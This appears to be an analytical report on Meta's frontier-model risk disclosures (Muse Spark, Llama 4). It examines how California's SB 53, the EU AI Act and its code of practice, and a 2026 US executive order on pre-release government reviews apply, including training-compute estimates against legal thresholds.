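Muse Spark's report is longer partly because the model is more capable. A company that rates a model high-risk and releases it anyway has to show that its safeguards work, and Meta spent several pages on refusals alone. But Meta also published scores for Code World Model and Glimmer, which were far from the frontier. Both had open weights, so the disclosures did not start with Meta's move to closed models. Closed weights probably did make it easier for Meta to be frank about Muse Spark's abilities, since it could block dangerous questions on its own servers.

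The change of team is the explanation that best fits the timing of Meta's risk reports. Meta Superintelligence Labs produced the Code World Model report in September 2025 and every Muse report since. Meta published nothing comparable with Llama 4, which came out before the lab existed. This doesn't show that the new team was the reason for the reports, because the company's critics, competitors and legal position were changing at the same time.

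California's new law probably influenced the 2026 framework, because several of the framework's new features closely match duties in the law. These include a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, reports to authorities on risks from internal use, and protection for whistleblowers. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because Meta published Maverick's scores five days before the governor signed it.

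### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its fullest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, a sum Meta far exceeds. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year;
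- publish a report when, or before, they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

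The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, because an AI system gives expert-level help with a weapon or acts without meaningful human oversight. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

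SB 53 requires a summary of results, which need not include scores. Meta could have brought the Llama 4 card much closer to this standard with a few sentences stating its chemical and biological finding and whether outsiders had taken part. The 150-page Muse Spark report is far more detailed than the law requires. Its date raises doubt about whether Meta met the law's deadline, which is the model's deployment, but Meta may have published an earlier version or a shorter statement at launch. It is also unclear whether the law covers Muse Spark, because Meta classified the model as frontier based on its capabilities, which doesn't show whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

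SB 53 does not reach Llama 4. Meta deployed Scout and Maverick nine months before the law took effect, and both are too small. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, which gives:

- Scout: 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Maverick: 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

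Scout is therefore about 25 times below California's threshold, and Maverick is about 45 times below. Identical models released today would still be exempt.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators, and give information to companies that build on the model. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

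The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They do not have to publish their risk assessments, so California's law is more useful to an ordinary reader, though the Act gives a regulator access to more of the evidence.

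Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta does not yet have to meet these rules for Llama 4. Even after that date, its obligations may be limited. Both models fall below 10²⁵ operations on the estimate above, although a regulator might reach a different answer for Maverick by counting some of the computation used for Behemoth, the model Maverick learned from. Meta could also argue that it never put the downloadable models on the European market, because Llama 4's licence excludes people and companies based in the EU. That argument would be weaker if Meta had built the models into a product it offered there.

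The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

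### The federal request

Meta also held back from a voluntary arrangement in the United States. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The reviews would check for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that officials had been pressing Meta by email to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on testing before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to provide early access. Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed.

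Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents when Stanciuc wrote on 24 June, and it is unclear whether Meta has since agreed to the reviews. Its public reports make the question less pressing than it would have been for Llama 4, but they don't replace a government review, because officials can test a model against classified knowledge of real threats that Meta's staff and consultants may not have.
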